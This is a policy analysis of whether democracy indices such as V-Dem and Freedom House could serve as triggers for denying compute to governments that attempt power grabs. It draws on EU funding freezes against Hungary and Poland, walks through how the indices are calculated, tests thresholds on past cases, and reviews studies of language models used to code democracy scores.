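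Hungary's reforms of 2026 look more like the MCC's successes. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, Péter Magyar's government set out to dismantle Orbán's system and regarded better relations with the EU as essential for unlocking the funds. It probably would have reformed without the freeze, but the money affected the timing and order of its work. Soltész (2026) reported in *Magyar Unlocks Billions Ahead of Reforms* that the finance minister planned to complete the recovery fund's milestones by the end of August, the EU's deadline. The May agreement also tied €2.2 billion to academic freedom, which gave the government a reason to settle the question of the university trusts early.

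### Did the freeze help to defeat the incumbents?

The best evidence that withholding money has changed a government's course comes from Poland. *Money Talks at the Polling Station* (Holesch 2026) uses an exit poll from the 2023 election in which about 2,600 voters answered each of the relevant questions. Voters named unblocking the EU funds more often than any other priority for the next government. Those who put it first had roughly three times the odds of other voters of choosing the opposition coalition over PiS, after adjusting for age, education, gender, area and religious practice. If other voters had split evenly between the two sides, tripled odds would mean that 75 percent of this group chose the opposition.

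The poll cannot show which came first. Some people may have turned against PiS because of the frozen money, while others may have already supported the opposition and adopted one of its main campaign themes. Holesch also found that a region's exposure to EU cohesion funds did not predict its vote once he accounted for who lived there. He concludes that voters responded to the public argument about the money rather than to losses they had felt themselves. The freeze may therefore have given the opposition a good issue, but voters may equally have been repeating what their party had told them.

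The Hungarian evidence is more mixed. Magyar made unlocking the funds central to his 2026 campaign, according to Transitions' *With days to go before a crucial election*. But Kinga Koranyi, a political scientist interviewed for the article, said that most Hungarians neither understood the dispute nor cared much about it. The economy had also stalled, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out, and voters often punish governments for that. The freeze may have contributed to the slowdown, so even voters who had never heard of the conditionality regulation could have reacted to its effects, though nobody has measured how many votes this changed.

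Survey experiments suggest that outside pressure does little to change people's minds. In *Enforcement and public opinion*, Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) gave a representative sample of Poles different arguments about the EU's financial penalties over judicial independence. Telling people that the procedure was fair or unfair, or warning them that Poland might leave the EU, made no detectable difference to whether they accepted the penalties. Information about how many Poles supported independent courts did increase acceptance, though mostly among people already inclined to accept the penalties. The researchers concluded that sanctions might not cause further backlash but were unlikely to create public pressure for reform.

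In a March 2023 experiment reported in *In defense of international sanctions*, Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker showed 2,000 people in Hungary and 2,000 in Poland hypothetical sets of sanctions with randomly varied features. Respondents were more willing to accept sanctions that were justified on rule-of-law grounds or supported by the domestic opposition. However, people who accept a sanction may still vote for the government that caused it.

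An opposition party may also lose support if it backs a freeze. In the 2024 European Parliament election, Hungary's Momentum party presented the freeze as a deserved result of corruption, and Transitions reports that this contributed to the party's collapse. In April 2025 Kinga Kollár, an MEP from Magyar's party, said that the loss of EU money had lowered living standards and would help the opposition. In a poll reported by Hungary Today, 64 percent of adults disapproved of a politician backing the suspension for party reasons, and 24 percent approved. The pollster, Nézőpont, is generally seen as close to Orbán's government, and the question invited disapproval. Still, Momentum's experience is consistent with the result. Magyar took the safer position of promising to bring the money home without endorsing the decision to withhold it.

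Governments and EU officials have long feared a "rally round the flag", in which citizens defend their leaders against outsiders. Blauberger and colleagues found the wider research divided, with one study finding a strong backlash against sanctions in Israel and another finding none in Russia. The Polish voters who cared most about the funds showed no sign of rallying. In Hungary, 82 percent of people agreed in 2025 that EU money should depend on the rule of law and democratic principles, according to Telex's *In EU 85 percent would link EU funds* (2025). But only 21 percent agreed fully, and supporting the principle is easier than supporting a particular cut.

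The freeze seems to have won limited reforms from Orbán and given both oppositions a useful promise. The evidence does not show that either government would have survived without the freeze, though it would be too strong to say that it mattered little.

### Who bore the cost, and whom they blamed

In Hungary, the duty to keep paying recipients during a suspension protected fewer people than intended. The Council suspended the money before the programmes had started, so nobody yet had a legal right to a grant, according to *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The government also kept control of the funds that the EU had not suspended. CEPS cites evidence that the government used this control to discriminate against recipients outside its political camp, notably the opposition-run city of Budapest. Withholding part of the money may therefore have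 increased the government's power over those who needed the rest.

CEPS says the EU was justified in banning new Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe funding for the trusts' universities, but that it explained the ban poorly and that the harm to students and researchers weakened public support for it. CEPS gives no polling on whom the students blamed.

Polls of the whole population suggest that party loyalty determined whom many people blamed. In December 2022, a few days before the Council's decision, the Publicus Institute's *Almost two-thirds of Hungarians think that Orbán and the government are responsible* reported a survey of 1,009 adults for the newspaper *Népszava*. Respondents could name more than one culprit.

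| Group | Blamed Orbán, his party or the government | Blamed the EU |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 61% | 20% |
| Voters for the united opposition | 91% | 4% |
| Undecided voters | 61% | 13% |
| Voters for Orbán's Fidesz party | 12% | 57% |

Another 31 percent of Fidesz voters blamed the opposition. So the voters Orbán most needed to keep were the least likely to hold him responsible. The undecided voters are more encouraging for the EU, because far more of them blamed the government than blamed Brussels. Soso Makaradze and his colleagues, who surveyed 2,000 Hungarians in 2023, told Transitions that the 41 percent who supported neither side had not split along party lines.

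Protecting bystanders from a sanction can also defeat its purpose. CEPS points out that if universities, towns and firms lose nothing, they have no reason to press their government to reform. In Hungary, the losses often fell on people other than the minister responsible.

### What changes when the aim is denial

A compute rule meant to deny a government the means for a power grab can succeed as long as the government cannot get enough compute elsewhere. This holds even if voters, ministers and students do not respond to pressure, the leader never reforms, and the leader's supporters blame foreigners. Hungary's government paid for substitute university programmes from its own budget, and a government that was denied compute would look for substitutes too.

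A denial rule could also harm bystanders less than the EU did. Keyholders could keep approving work for hospitals and universities, because harming them would not make the rule more effective. But keyholders would need a way to check that a ministry was not running its surveillance system through a hospital's account.

Money has mostly helped governments that already wanted to reform, and few of the reforms that Parks counted concerned political rights. If the keyholders refused compute to a government by mistake, they therefore could not honestly tell it, as supporters of conditional aid can, that even a harsh decision encourages a country to improve. The case for refusing compute has to rest on the harm that the refusal prevents, which depends on how often the assessor is right about which governments are dangerous.

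## How V-Dem and Freedom House score a country

V-Dem scores a country by asking several experts the same questions and combining their answers with a statistical model. At Freedom House, analysts propose scores, which colleagues and outside advisers then review. A keyholder who refuses a government's orders because of a falling score is therefore relying on the judgement of these experts, analysts and reviewers.

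### From one question to a score

One of V-Dem's questions is "Is there media bias against opposition parties or candidates?" Experts answer on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means the press and broadcasters cover only the official party, or there is no political coverage or no opposition to cover. A 4 means they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially.

V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country. In the latest round it recruited an average of 5.1 for each set of questions (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). About 85 percent of the experts are academics. For most countries, at least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. The experts work without seeing one another's answers.

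V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, partly because taking part could be dangerous in a repressive country. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, has pointed out that the experts also don't record the facts behind their answers. A government that disputes its score therefore can't find out who gave it or why, whereas the Commission had to show Hungary its evidence.

Two experts can agree about a country's media and still choose different answers. Suppose both experts judge the media's fairness to be 0.4 on a continuous scale. A lenient expert who answers 3 for anything above 0.2 would choose 3, while a strict one who answers 3 only above 0.6 would choose 2. If V-Dem simply averaged the answers, the score would depend on which experts it recruited.

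V-Dem's measurement model therefore estimates where each expert draws the line between answers. An expert gives answer *k* when

*c*(*k*) < *z* + *e* ≤ *c*(*k* + 1)

Here *z* is the country's true value, *e* is the expert's error, and *c*(*k*) is the point at which that expert moves up to answer *k*. The model estimates all of these from the pattern of agreement among experts. It gives less weight to an expert whose answers often don't fit the pattern.

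If every expert rated only one country, the model could not distinguish five strict experts from a country with biased media. V-Dem addresses this in two ways. About 12 percent of its experts have rated more than one country over a long period. Experts can also rate "anchoring vignettes", which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert gives a 2 to an imaginary country that most others give a 3, the model can treat this as evidence that the expert is strict.

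The vignettes are optional, and Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that even extensive rating of several countries does not make scores fully comparable. This matters more for a trigger that sets one minimum score for all countries than for one based on a fall in a country's own score, because an expert who is equally strict every year distorts comparisons between years only a little. But experts leave, and their replacements may have different standards.

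### How the answers become the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem (2026) combines the media-bias question with related ones in an index of freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. It then combines this index with four others to make the Electoral Democracy Index, *E*:

*E* = ½ × (officials × suffrage × elections × association × expression) + ½ × (officials/8 + suffrage/8 + elections/4 + association/4 + expression/4)

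The five terms are elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression, each scored from 0 to 1. In the first half of the formula, a zero on any component makes the product zero, because the right to vote means little if the opposition cannot run for office. The second half lets a high score on one component partly make up for a low score on another.

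The liberal component, *L*, is the average of three more indices: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The Liberal Democracy Index is then:

LDI = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an *E* of 0.5 and a perfect *L* would score 0.5 overall.

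The table gives the scores of Ostavia, the invented country from the MCC example, before and after its government weakens either the courts or the media.

| Score | At first | Courts weakened | Media weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suffrage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean elections | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Freedom of association | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.45** |
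| Electoral Democracy Index (*E*) | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.495 |
| Equality before the law | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.70 | **0.40** | 0.70 |
| Legislative constraints | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Liberal component (*L*) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Liberal Democracy Index** | **0.454** | **0.405** | **0.372** |

In the first column, the product of the five electoral components is 0.42 and their weighted average is 0.8125, so *E* is 0.616. Raising *E* to the power 1.585 gives 0.464. The index is 0.25 × 0.464 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.464 × 0.70 = 0.454.

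The government's attack on the courts lowers the judicial constraints index by 0.30 but the Liberal Democracy Index by only 0.05. An equal fall in freedom of expression lowers the Liberal Democracy Index by 0.08. Viktor Orbán's government attacked the courts early, so a rule based on this index alone could react weakly to the first stage of a similar power grab. V-Dem publishes the judicial index separately, so a drafter could use both.

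V-Dem publishes an interval around each estimate that, according to the model, has a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. To get the interval for an index, V-Dem draws 900 plausible values for each component and recalculates the index with each set.

If Ostavia's interval extended 0.045 either side of its score, it would run from about 0.41 to 0.50 before the attack on the courts and from 0.36 to 0.45 afterwards. If the errors in the two years were independent and normally distributed, there would be about a 22 percent chance that the true score had not fallen. The real chance is probably smaller, because many of the same experts rate both years and their errors partly cancel out. But the interval does not account for a mistake that all the experts share.

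### When scores appear and why they change later

V-Dem has released its data every March since 2020, and each release covers the previous calendar year. *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (Larsson 2026) reports that the March 2026 release, which covered 2025, showed nearly a quarter of the world's countries becoming less democratic and the United States declining at unprecedented speed. A power grab in January 2025 would have appeared in the data 14 months later, and one in December three months later.

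A power grab late in the year also has less effect on the annual score, which is an average weighted by days. If an index drops from 0.60 to 0.40 on 1 October, the score for that year is about 0.55. V-Dem publishes a separate file with scores for particular dates, which shows the full drop, but it comes out no earlier than the annual scores.

V-Dem's scores for past years change too. *Download the data* warns users not to compare index values from different releases. Experts can correct their old ratings, some experts leave and others join, and the model then re-estimates the whole series.

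V-Dem has retroactively revised its classification of India. Its March 2020 report still counted India as a democracy in 2019, though one that had almost lost that status. A year later, V-Dem classified India as an "electoral autocracy", its term for a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democracy. By March 2024, it dated the change to 2018. A rule tied to this classification would not have been triggered in 2020, although V-Dem later estimated that India had fallen short of democracy in both 2018 and 2019.

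A drafter should therefore measure any fall between two years using scores from the same release. Otherwise, a revision to the scores could be treated as a change in the country. The drafter also has to decide what happens if a later release moves an old score back across the threshold, since keyholders may already have refused orders because of the original score.

### Freedom House and faster sources

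In its annual *Freedom in the World* report, Freedom House asks 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, each worth up to 4 points, for a maximum of 100. An analyst writes a report on the country and proposes scores, which staff and outside advisers discuss at review meetings. They start from the previous year's score and generally change it only if events during the year justify it.

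Freedom House then classifies the country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It gives political rights and civil liberties equal weight in this step, even though civil liberties carry more points. Two countries with the same total out of 100 can therefore end up in different classes.

For most countries, Freedom House publishes a written account of its reasons, so a government has specific claims to dispute. It does not publish uncertainty intervals, however, so readers can't tell whether a change of one or two points is larger than the likely error. V-Dem publishes these intervals but gives no written account of the reasons for a country's scores.

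V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has a correlation of 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights ratings, which suggests that the two rank countries in broadly the same order. But much of the correlation comes from large differences between countries, such as the gap between Norway and North Korea, so it does not show that both would lower a country's score in the same year after the same power grab.

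Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gets results much faster. It surveys academics several times a year and asks them to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. V-Dem's first scores for 2025 came out 13 months after that survey. But Bright Line Watch follows only one country in this detail, and a rule covering many countries would need a similar panel in each.

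Another approach, recommended by the research consortium Democratic Erosion (2025), is to record specific events, such as an anti-democratic statement by a head of government or a pro-democracy protest. A list of dated events is easier to check than a score, but someone would still have to decide which events matter and how much.

### Do gloomy experts exaggerate the decline?

The most serious challenge to these scores came from *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Little and Meng looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how well governing parties do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. If more governments were rigging elections, one might expect governing parties to lose less often, but Little and Meng did not find this.

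Little and Meng considered two reasons why experts saw a decline that these indicators did not show. Leaders might be undermining democracy in subtler ways, or experts might be giving their own countries lower scores because they keep hearing that democracy is in trouble everywhere. They did not rule out a real decline that only human judgement could detect, but thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming one.

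V-Dem's researchers replied that counting election results can miss subtle erosion. Freedom House's response, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators. Little and Meng relied on measures such as election outcomes and killings of journalists, while Freedom House also scores conditions that are harder to count. For example, a count of killings would not detect a government that controls newspapers by having friendly businesses buy them. Even counting killings involves judgement, because someone has to decide whether a journalist died because of their work.

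Orbán lost Hungary's 2026 election, which showed that voters could still remove the government. Little and Meng think observers should take this kind of evidence seriously. But his defeat doesn't show that the courts and media had been free during his 16 years in power. A drafter who mainly wants to know whether voters can change their government should give election results more weight than a drafter who wants to protect the courts.

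In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observed facts to predict the scores that V-Dem, Freedom House and another index, Polity, would give. The predicted scores showed a global decline, but it began later and was smaller than in some of the original indices. This suggests that the decline is real but that some indices may overstate it. The finding deserves attention because Gerring and a co-author, Daniel Pemstein, belong to V-Dem and had no obvious reason to want it.

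In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who took part in 2024. Of those surveyed, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. Their pessimism about the world may affect how they rate their own country, or experts in declining countries may assume that the rest of the world is declining too.

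To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues asked roughly half the experts about global democracy first and their own country second, and reversed the order for the rest. They also asked whether local restaurants had improved, to see whether thinking about global democracy put people in a worse mood generally. On the scale below, 0 means things got much worse and 1 means they got much better.

| Topic | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
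|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made experts more pessimistic about restaurants, but the researchers found no clear effect on the experts' views of local democracy. They also compared the survey answers with the experts' V-Dem ratings from 2012 to 2023. Changes in those ratings tracked experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world.

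This evidence is useful but not conclusive. The interval includes a drop of up to 0.11, which would be large. More importantly, the question order could only remind experts of what they already believed. If years of bad news had made nearly all of them gloomier, the news would also have affected those who answered about their own country first, and the experiment would not have detected the change.

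Governments with falling scores often also accuse the experts of sharing a liberal ideology and marking down conservative or nationalist leaders. V-Dem has tested whether ratings depend on traits such as an expert's age, sex, education and employment, or on their ideas about democracy. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin was consistently linked to the ratings, with domestic experts harsher than foreign ones. This counts against the complaint that hostile foreigners drive the scores down.

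Bright Line Watch's researchers ran similar checks on their American panel in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*. Respondents who had worked for V-Dem or spoke out about American democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the rest, although the researchers said they could not test Little and Meng's theory directly.

Each of these tests compares one group of experts with another, so it can detect a biased minority but not a slant that nearly everyone on the panel shares. The traits that Coppedge and colleagues list also do not include party preference. V-Dem's tests have therefore not ruled out ideological bias, though the charge remains unproven.

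A shared bias would matter most for a rule with a fixed minimum score. If experts everywhere slowly became more pessimistic, many countries could fall below the minimum without any new abuse by their governments. A slow shift like this is less likely to explain a sudden fall in one country's score while its neighbours' scores stay steady.

### Language models as coders

Two language models tested as a possible way to avoid the experts' biases had biases of their own. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 the wording of 54 V-Dem questions for 171 countries in 2023. On average, GPT-4o's answers were 0.28 points lower than the experts' and Llama's were 0.5 points higher. Llama rated 97 percent of countries higher than the experts did.

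Averaging the two models reduced the gap to about 0.1, but only because their errors happened to run in opposite directions. Choosing a balanced pair would require measuring each model's bias first, which Weidmann and colleagues could do only by comparing the models with human experts. The models also differed most from the experts in countries where the experts disagreed most among themselves, which is where a second opinion would be most valuable. These countries tended to be poorer and less democratic.

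*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the test on 53 of the questions with newer models. JEV is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and V-Dem's across the questions for each country, averaged over all countries.

| Model | Correlation with V-Dem | Exact matches, all answers | Exact matches, answers that changed from 2022 |
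|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | 51% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The last column matters most for a trigger, which has to detect change. The newer models did hardly better there than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Only 877 of the 9,041 scores had changed from the year before, so someone who copied V-Dem's 2022 scores would have matched about 90 percent of the 2023 ones, far more than any model did, but would have missed every power grab that began in 2023. High overall agreement with V-Dem is therefore a poor reason to base a trigger on a coder's scores, whether the coder is a person or a model.

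The newer models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their developers trained them after V-Dem published its scores for 2023, and the training data may have included some of the answers. GPT-6 Luna was also badly overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91 percent but matched V-Dem only 52 percent of the time.

These figures probably understate what current AI can do. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave the models only a country's name, the year and the question. They also used cheaper models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-6 Luna and Qwen. A stronger model that could search court rulings and news reports might do much better, especially on recent changes.

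Maerz has outlined a pilot study in which an OpenAI model with web access would gather referenced background information for each country, year and question, and suggest a score. V-Dem's experts would then check the information and make their own judgement. If this works, V-Dem could publish the evidence behind a change in a score.

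## Choosing a threshold and testing it on past cases

On V-Dem's latest scores, one reasonable-looking threshold would have keyholders refuse orders from about a quarter of the world's governments, while another would have them refuse orders only from the United States. Both thresholds use the same experts and data, so a drafter has to choose the threshold at least as carefully as the index.

### Five kinds of threshold

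A fixed level is the easiest rule to write and check. Keyholders might refuse any government whose country scores below 0.50 on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. A government could not avoid this rule by dismantling democracy slowly. But about 110 of 179 countries scored below 0.50 in 2025, according to V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Many of them have been undemocratic for decades, so the rule does not separate new power grabs from old dictatorships. It can also miss a steep fall from a high starting point, as in 2025, when the United States lost 0.18 and still scored 0.57.

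A rule based on a fall over a set period compares a country with its own past, but the drafter has to choose the period. A one-year rule mostly catches coups. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall than the United States. Five of those falls followed military coups, and the sixth a "self-coup" by Tunisia's president, who seized powers beyond those of his office. Hungary's index fell by 0.45 over 16 years, an average of less than 0.03 a year, so a one-year rule would probably have missed it. The largest one-year fall in V-Dem's data, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. A drafter who wants to catch only falls caused by a country's own government has to exclude such cases.

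A change of regime class is easier to explain to the public. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, and a rule could take effect when V-Dem stops classifying a country as a democracy. But V-Dem makes these classes by dividing a continuous scale, and four of its five principal investigators call the breakpoints arbitrary in a commentary printed with the 2026 report. In 2025, 21 countries were so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. For example, V-Dem counts Mexico and Indonesia as autocracies but marks both as possible democracies.

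A drafter could also require several indices to agree. The Pew Research Center lists three organisations with new ratings of American democracy: V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. If two of the three had to report a serious decline, one organisation's mistake could not trigger the rule. However, the rule could not be triggered until the second organisation reported, and both might repeat a mistake common among experts.

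Finally, the trigger can be an event, such as soldiers closing parliament. Keyholders could then act the same night without waiting for a score. An event trigger works badly against a gradual takeover through legislation, like Hungary's.

### Using the uncertainty interval

V-Dem publishes a standard deviation with each score, usually 0.05 to 0.06 for countries in the middle of the scale. A cautious rule acts only if the whole interval lies below the line:

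score + *k* × standard deviation < threshold

Setting *k* to 1 gives roughly V-Dem's 68 percent interval. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a country whose upper limit is on the line has about a 16 percent chance of really being above it. Setting *k* to 2 reduces that chance to about 2 percent.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and keyholders can act only if a country's whole interval is below it. The American score is 0.57, but V-Dem's interval runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so keyholders would not act. Hungary's interval, from 0.28 to 0.36, is entirely below the threshold.

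This caution delays the trigger. Setting *k* to 1 in effect lowers the threshold by about 0.05, and a country declining at Hungary's average pace takes almost two years to fall that far.

A rule based on a fall has to allow for error in two scores. If each has a standard deviation of 0.054 and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.054² + 0.054²) = 0.076

The American fall of 0.18 is more than twice that, so it is very unlikely to be noise. Most yearly changes are much smaller. Between 2024 and 2025, only four of the 179 countries had a statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index in either direction. A rule that required a significant change from one year to the next would produce few false alarms but would almost never detect a slow decline.

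### V-Dem's own rule for a period of decline

V-Dem deals with slow declines by adding up small falls. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set out the rule. A period of "autocratization", meaning a move away from democracy, begins when the Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.01 in a year. It counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. The period ends when one of these things happens:

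- the index rises by 0.03 or more in a single year;
- it rises by 0.10 or more gradually;
- five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01.

Suppose a country's annual scores are 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.69. The first fall of 0.02 opens a possible period of decline, but the total fall reaches 0.10 only with the last score, five years after the starting point. V-Dem then dates the decline from the first fall. A country that lost 0.009 every year would never meet the rule, even after losing 0.18 over 20 years.

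Keyholders have to act while a decline is happening, whereas researchers can date it in hindsight. V-Dem's 2026 report added ten countries to its list of those in decline, and dated the start of the decline to 2012 in Croatia, 2015 in Cambodia and 2020 in the United Kingdom. The list now has 44 countries, about a quarter of those V-Dem covers, and few drafters would want keyholders to refuse all of them.

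V-Dem also applies this rule to its electoral index, so attacks on the courts and parliament do not count. The electoral index fell by 0.10 in the United States in 2025, while the liberal index fell by 0.18.

### Four countries under six rules

The table gives current V-Dem scores for four countries where people have accused a government of a power grab. Nord and colleagues report full scores for 2025 and the size of earlier changes, so the Hungarian figure for 2009 and the Polish figure for 2022 come from subtraction.

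| Country | Earlier Liberal Democracy Index | 2025, with 68% interval | Electoral Democracy Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.77 (2009) | 0.32 (0.28–0.36) | 0.42 |
| Poland | 0.41 (2022) | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.79 (2023), 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (0.51–0.62) | 0.74 |
| South Korea | Not given | 0.74 (0.68–0.80) | 0.82 |

The next table applies six rules to the past cases. Each cell gives the year whose score meets the rule, then the date when that score was public. Some dates are limits rather than exact dates. A drafter should run the same test on V-Dem's full yearly file before adopting any rule.

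| Rule | Hungary | Poland | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal index below 0.50 | 2014 or later; public 2016 at the earliest | 2022 or earlier; public by March 2023 | No | No |
| One-year fall of 0.18 on the liberal index | No | No | 2025; March 2026 | No |
| V-Dem's rule for a decline | Mid-2010s or earlier; public 2016 at the earliest | 2022 or earlier; public by March 2023 | 2025; March 2026 | 2023 or earlier; public by March 2024 |
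| V-Dem class changes from democracy to autocracy | 2018; March 2020 | No | No | No |
| Same, and Freedom House no longer rates the country Free | 2018; March 2020 | No | No | No |
| Troops or emergency powers used to close parliament | No clear event | No clear event | No clear event | 3 December 2024; same night |

In Hungary, a rule based on the level of the score or V-Dem's rule for a decline would have been triggered years before the EU acted. Nord and colleagues estimate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's score as much as the United States' score had fallen by 2025, which dates a fall of more than 0.20 to about 2014. But the earliest dataset V-Dem offers for download is from 2016, so nobody could have acted on its data much earlier. By then the governing party had controlled the Constitutional Court for several years.

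The class rule would have triggered later. V-Dem now dates Hungary's change to an electoral autocracy to 2018, but first announced it in March 2020. Freedom House had already lowered Hungary from Free to Partly Free in February 2019, so requiring both downgrades would have added no delay.

The EU suspended funds to Hungary on 15 December 2022, 33 months after V-Dem announced that the country had become an electoral autocracy. The EU's conditionality regulation did not apply until January 2021, but if it had included a rule tied to V-Dem's index, the EU could have suspended the funds on the regulation's first day, almost two years before the Council did. However, the Council's decision identified specific faults for Hungary to correct, which V-Dem's classification would not have done.

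An index would also have been slower to release the money. The Council lifted its measures in October 2026, five months after Péter Magyar took office. V-Dem's scores for 2026 are due in March 2027, so a rule tied to them would still be penalising Hungary for Orbán's conduct. Poland's score took more than one annual update to recover, rising from 0.41 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2025. The 2023 data, which mostly described the outgoing Law and Justice government, remained the latest available until March 2025, when Donald Tusk had been prime minister for 15 months.

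V-Dem never classed Poland as an autocracy, and voters removed the government in 2023. An alarm in 2022 would therefore be false if the rule is meant to catch only completed power grabs, but not if it is also meant to catch attempts.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members voted the decree down within hours. V-Dem's scores for 2024 came out in March 2025, after the assembly had impeached Yoon. V-Dem also dates the end of South Korea's decline to 2023, which means that the country's electoral index hardly fell in 2024, because a decree that lasted about six hours has little effect on a yearly score.

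On current data, though, South Korea had met V-Dem's rule for a decline by the end of 2023. Keyholders would have had a warning by March 2024, about nine months before the troops arrived. This is the best result for an index in the four cases, but the rule flags dozens of countries at a time, and soldiers enter parliament within the year in only a few of them. To act on the warning, keyholders would have had to refuse the South Korean government for nine months because of a gradual decline.

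### The dispute over the American score

V-Dem released its 2026 report on 17 March, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy*. Donald Trump had been back in office for almost 14 months. Nord and colleagues conclude that American democracy is back at its 1965 level and that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

The score for Congress's checks on the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Nord and colleagues point out that the administration cancelled or moved federal funding without Congress and dismissed inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, and judicial constraints on the president fell from 0.90 to 0.84 in a year. Election scores did not change, because experts rate elections only in election years and the latest ratings described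 the 2024 vote.

Some of the disagreement comes from within V-Dem. The four principal investigators who wrote the commentary object to the report's "inflated language" and think it overstates the global decline. But they do not dispute the American figures, and they call the American decline the big story of the year. V-Dem's uncertainty estimates also weaken the headline about lost status, because they show that the United States could still be a liberal democracy.

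Supporters of the administration dispute the premise, arguing that an elected president who takes control of the executive branch is doing what the voters chose and the Constitution allows. Nord and colleagues describe the "unitary executive" theory, under which the president alone holds executive power, as a fringe doctrine. That label is hard to defend under current American law, since the Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2020 when it let the president dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency at will.

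The fall of 0.04 in 2024 is also awkward, because Joe Biden was president that year. Nord and colleagues think Trump's attacks on the media during the campaign probably lowered the score for free expression. If so, a trigger could count a challenger's conduct against the government in office.

None of this explains away the events behind the 2025 scores, and a fall of 0.18 is well outside the likely measurement error. It is harder to judge whether a president's aggressive use of disputed powers amounts to a power grab while elections remain free. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which supports V-Dem's judgement that the electoral system was still working but does not show that Congress had restrained the president in 2025. Keyholders bound to the index would have had to take a side on that question in the country where refusing compute would probably matter most.

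### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate rule produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take 1,000 country-years, meaning one year in one country counted 1,000 times, and suppose that 20 of them contain a power grab. A rule catches 90 percent of the power grabs and wrongly goes off in 5 percent of the quiet years:

Hits = 0.90 × 20 = 18

False alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

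Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 percent, are real. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrong in 5% of quiet years | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Catches 90%, wrong in 1% | 18 | 2 | 10 | 65% |
| Catches 70%, wrong in 1% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 59% |
| Two indices like the one in the top row, with independent errors | 16 | 4 | 2 | 87% |
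| Two such indices that share half their false alarms | 16 | 4 | 25 | 40% |

A stricter threshold, such as one that uses the uncertainty interval, might move a rule from the top row to the third. That would prevent about 39 false alarms, but the rule would miss four more power grabs. Requiring two indices to agree helps a lot if they make unrelated mistakes, but much less if both rely on experts who follow the same news.

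The frequency of alarms also depends on how many countries the rule covers. If a compute rule covered 20 countries with large data centres, it would take 50 years to accumulate 1,000 country-years, so the rule in the top row would produce about one false alarm a year and a correct one roughly every three years. Power grabs may also be rarer in such countries. If there were five per 1,000 country-years instead of 20, only about 8 percent of alarms would be correct.

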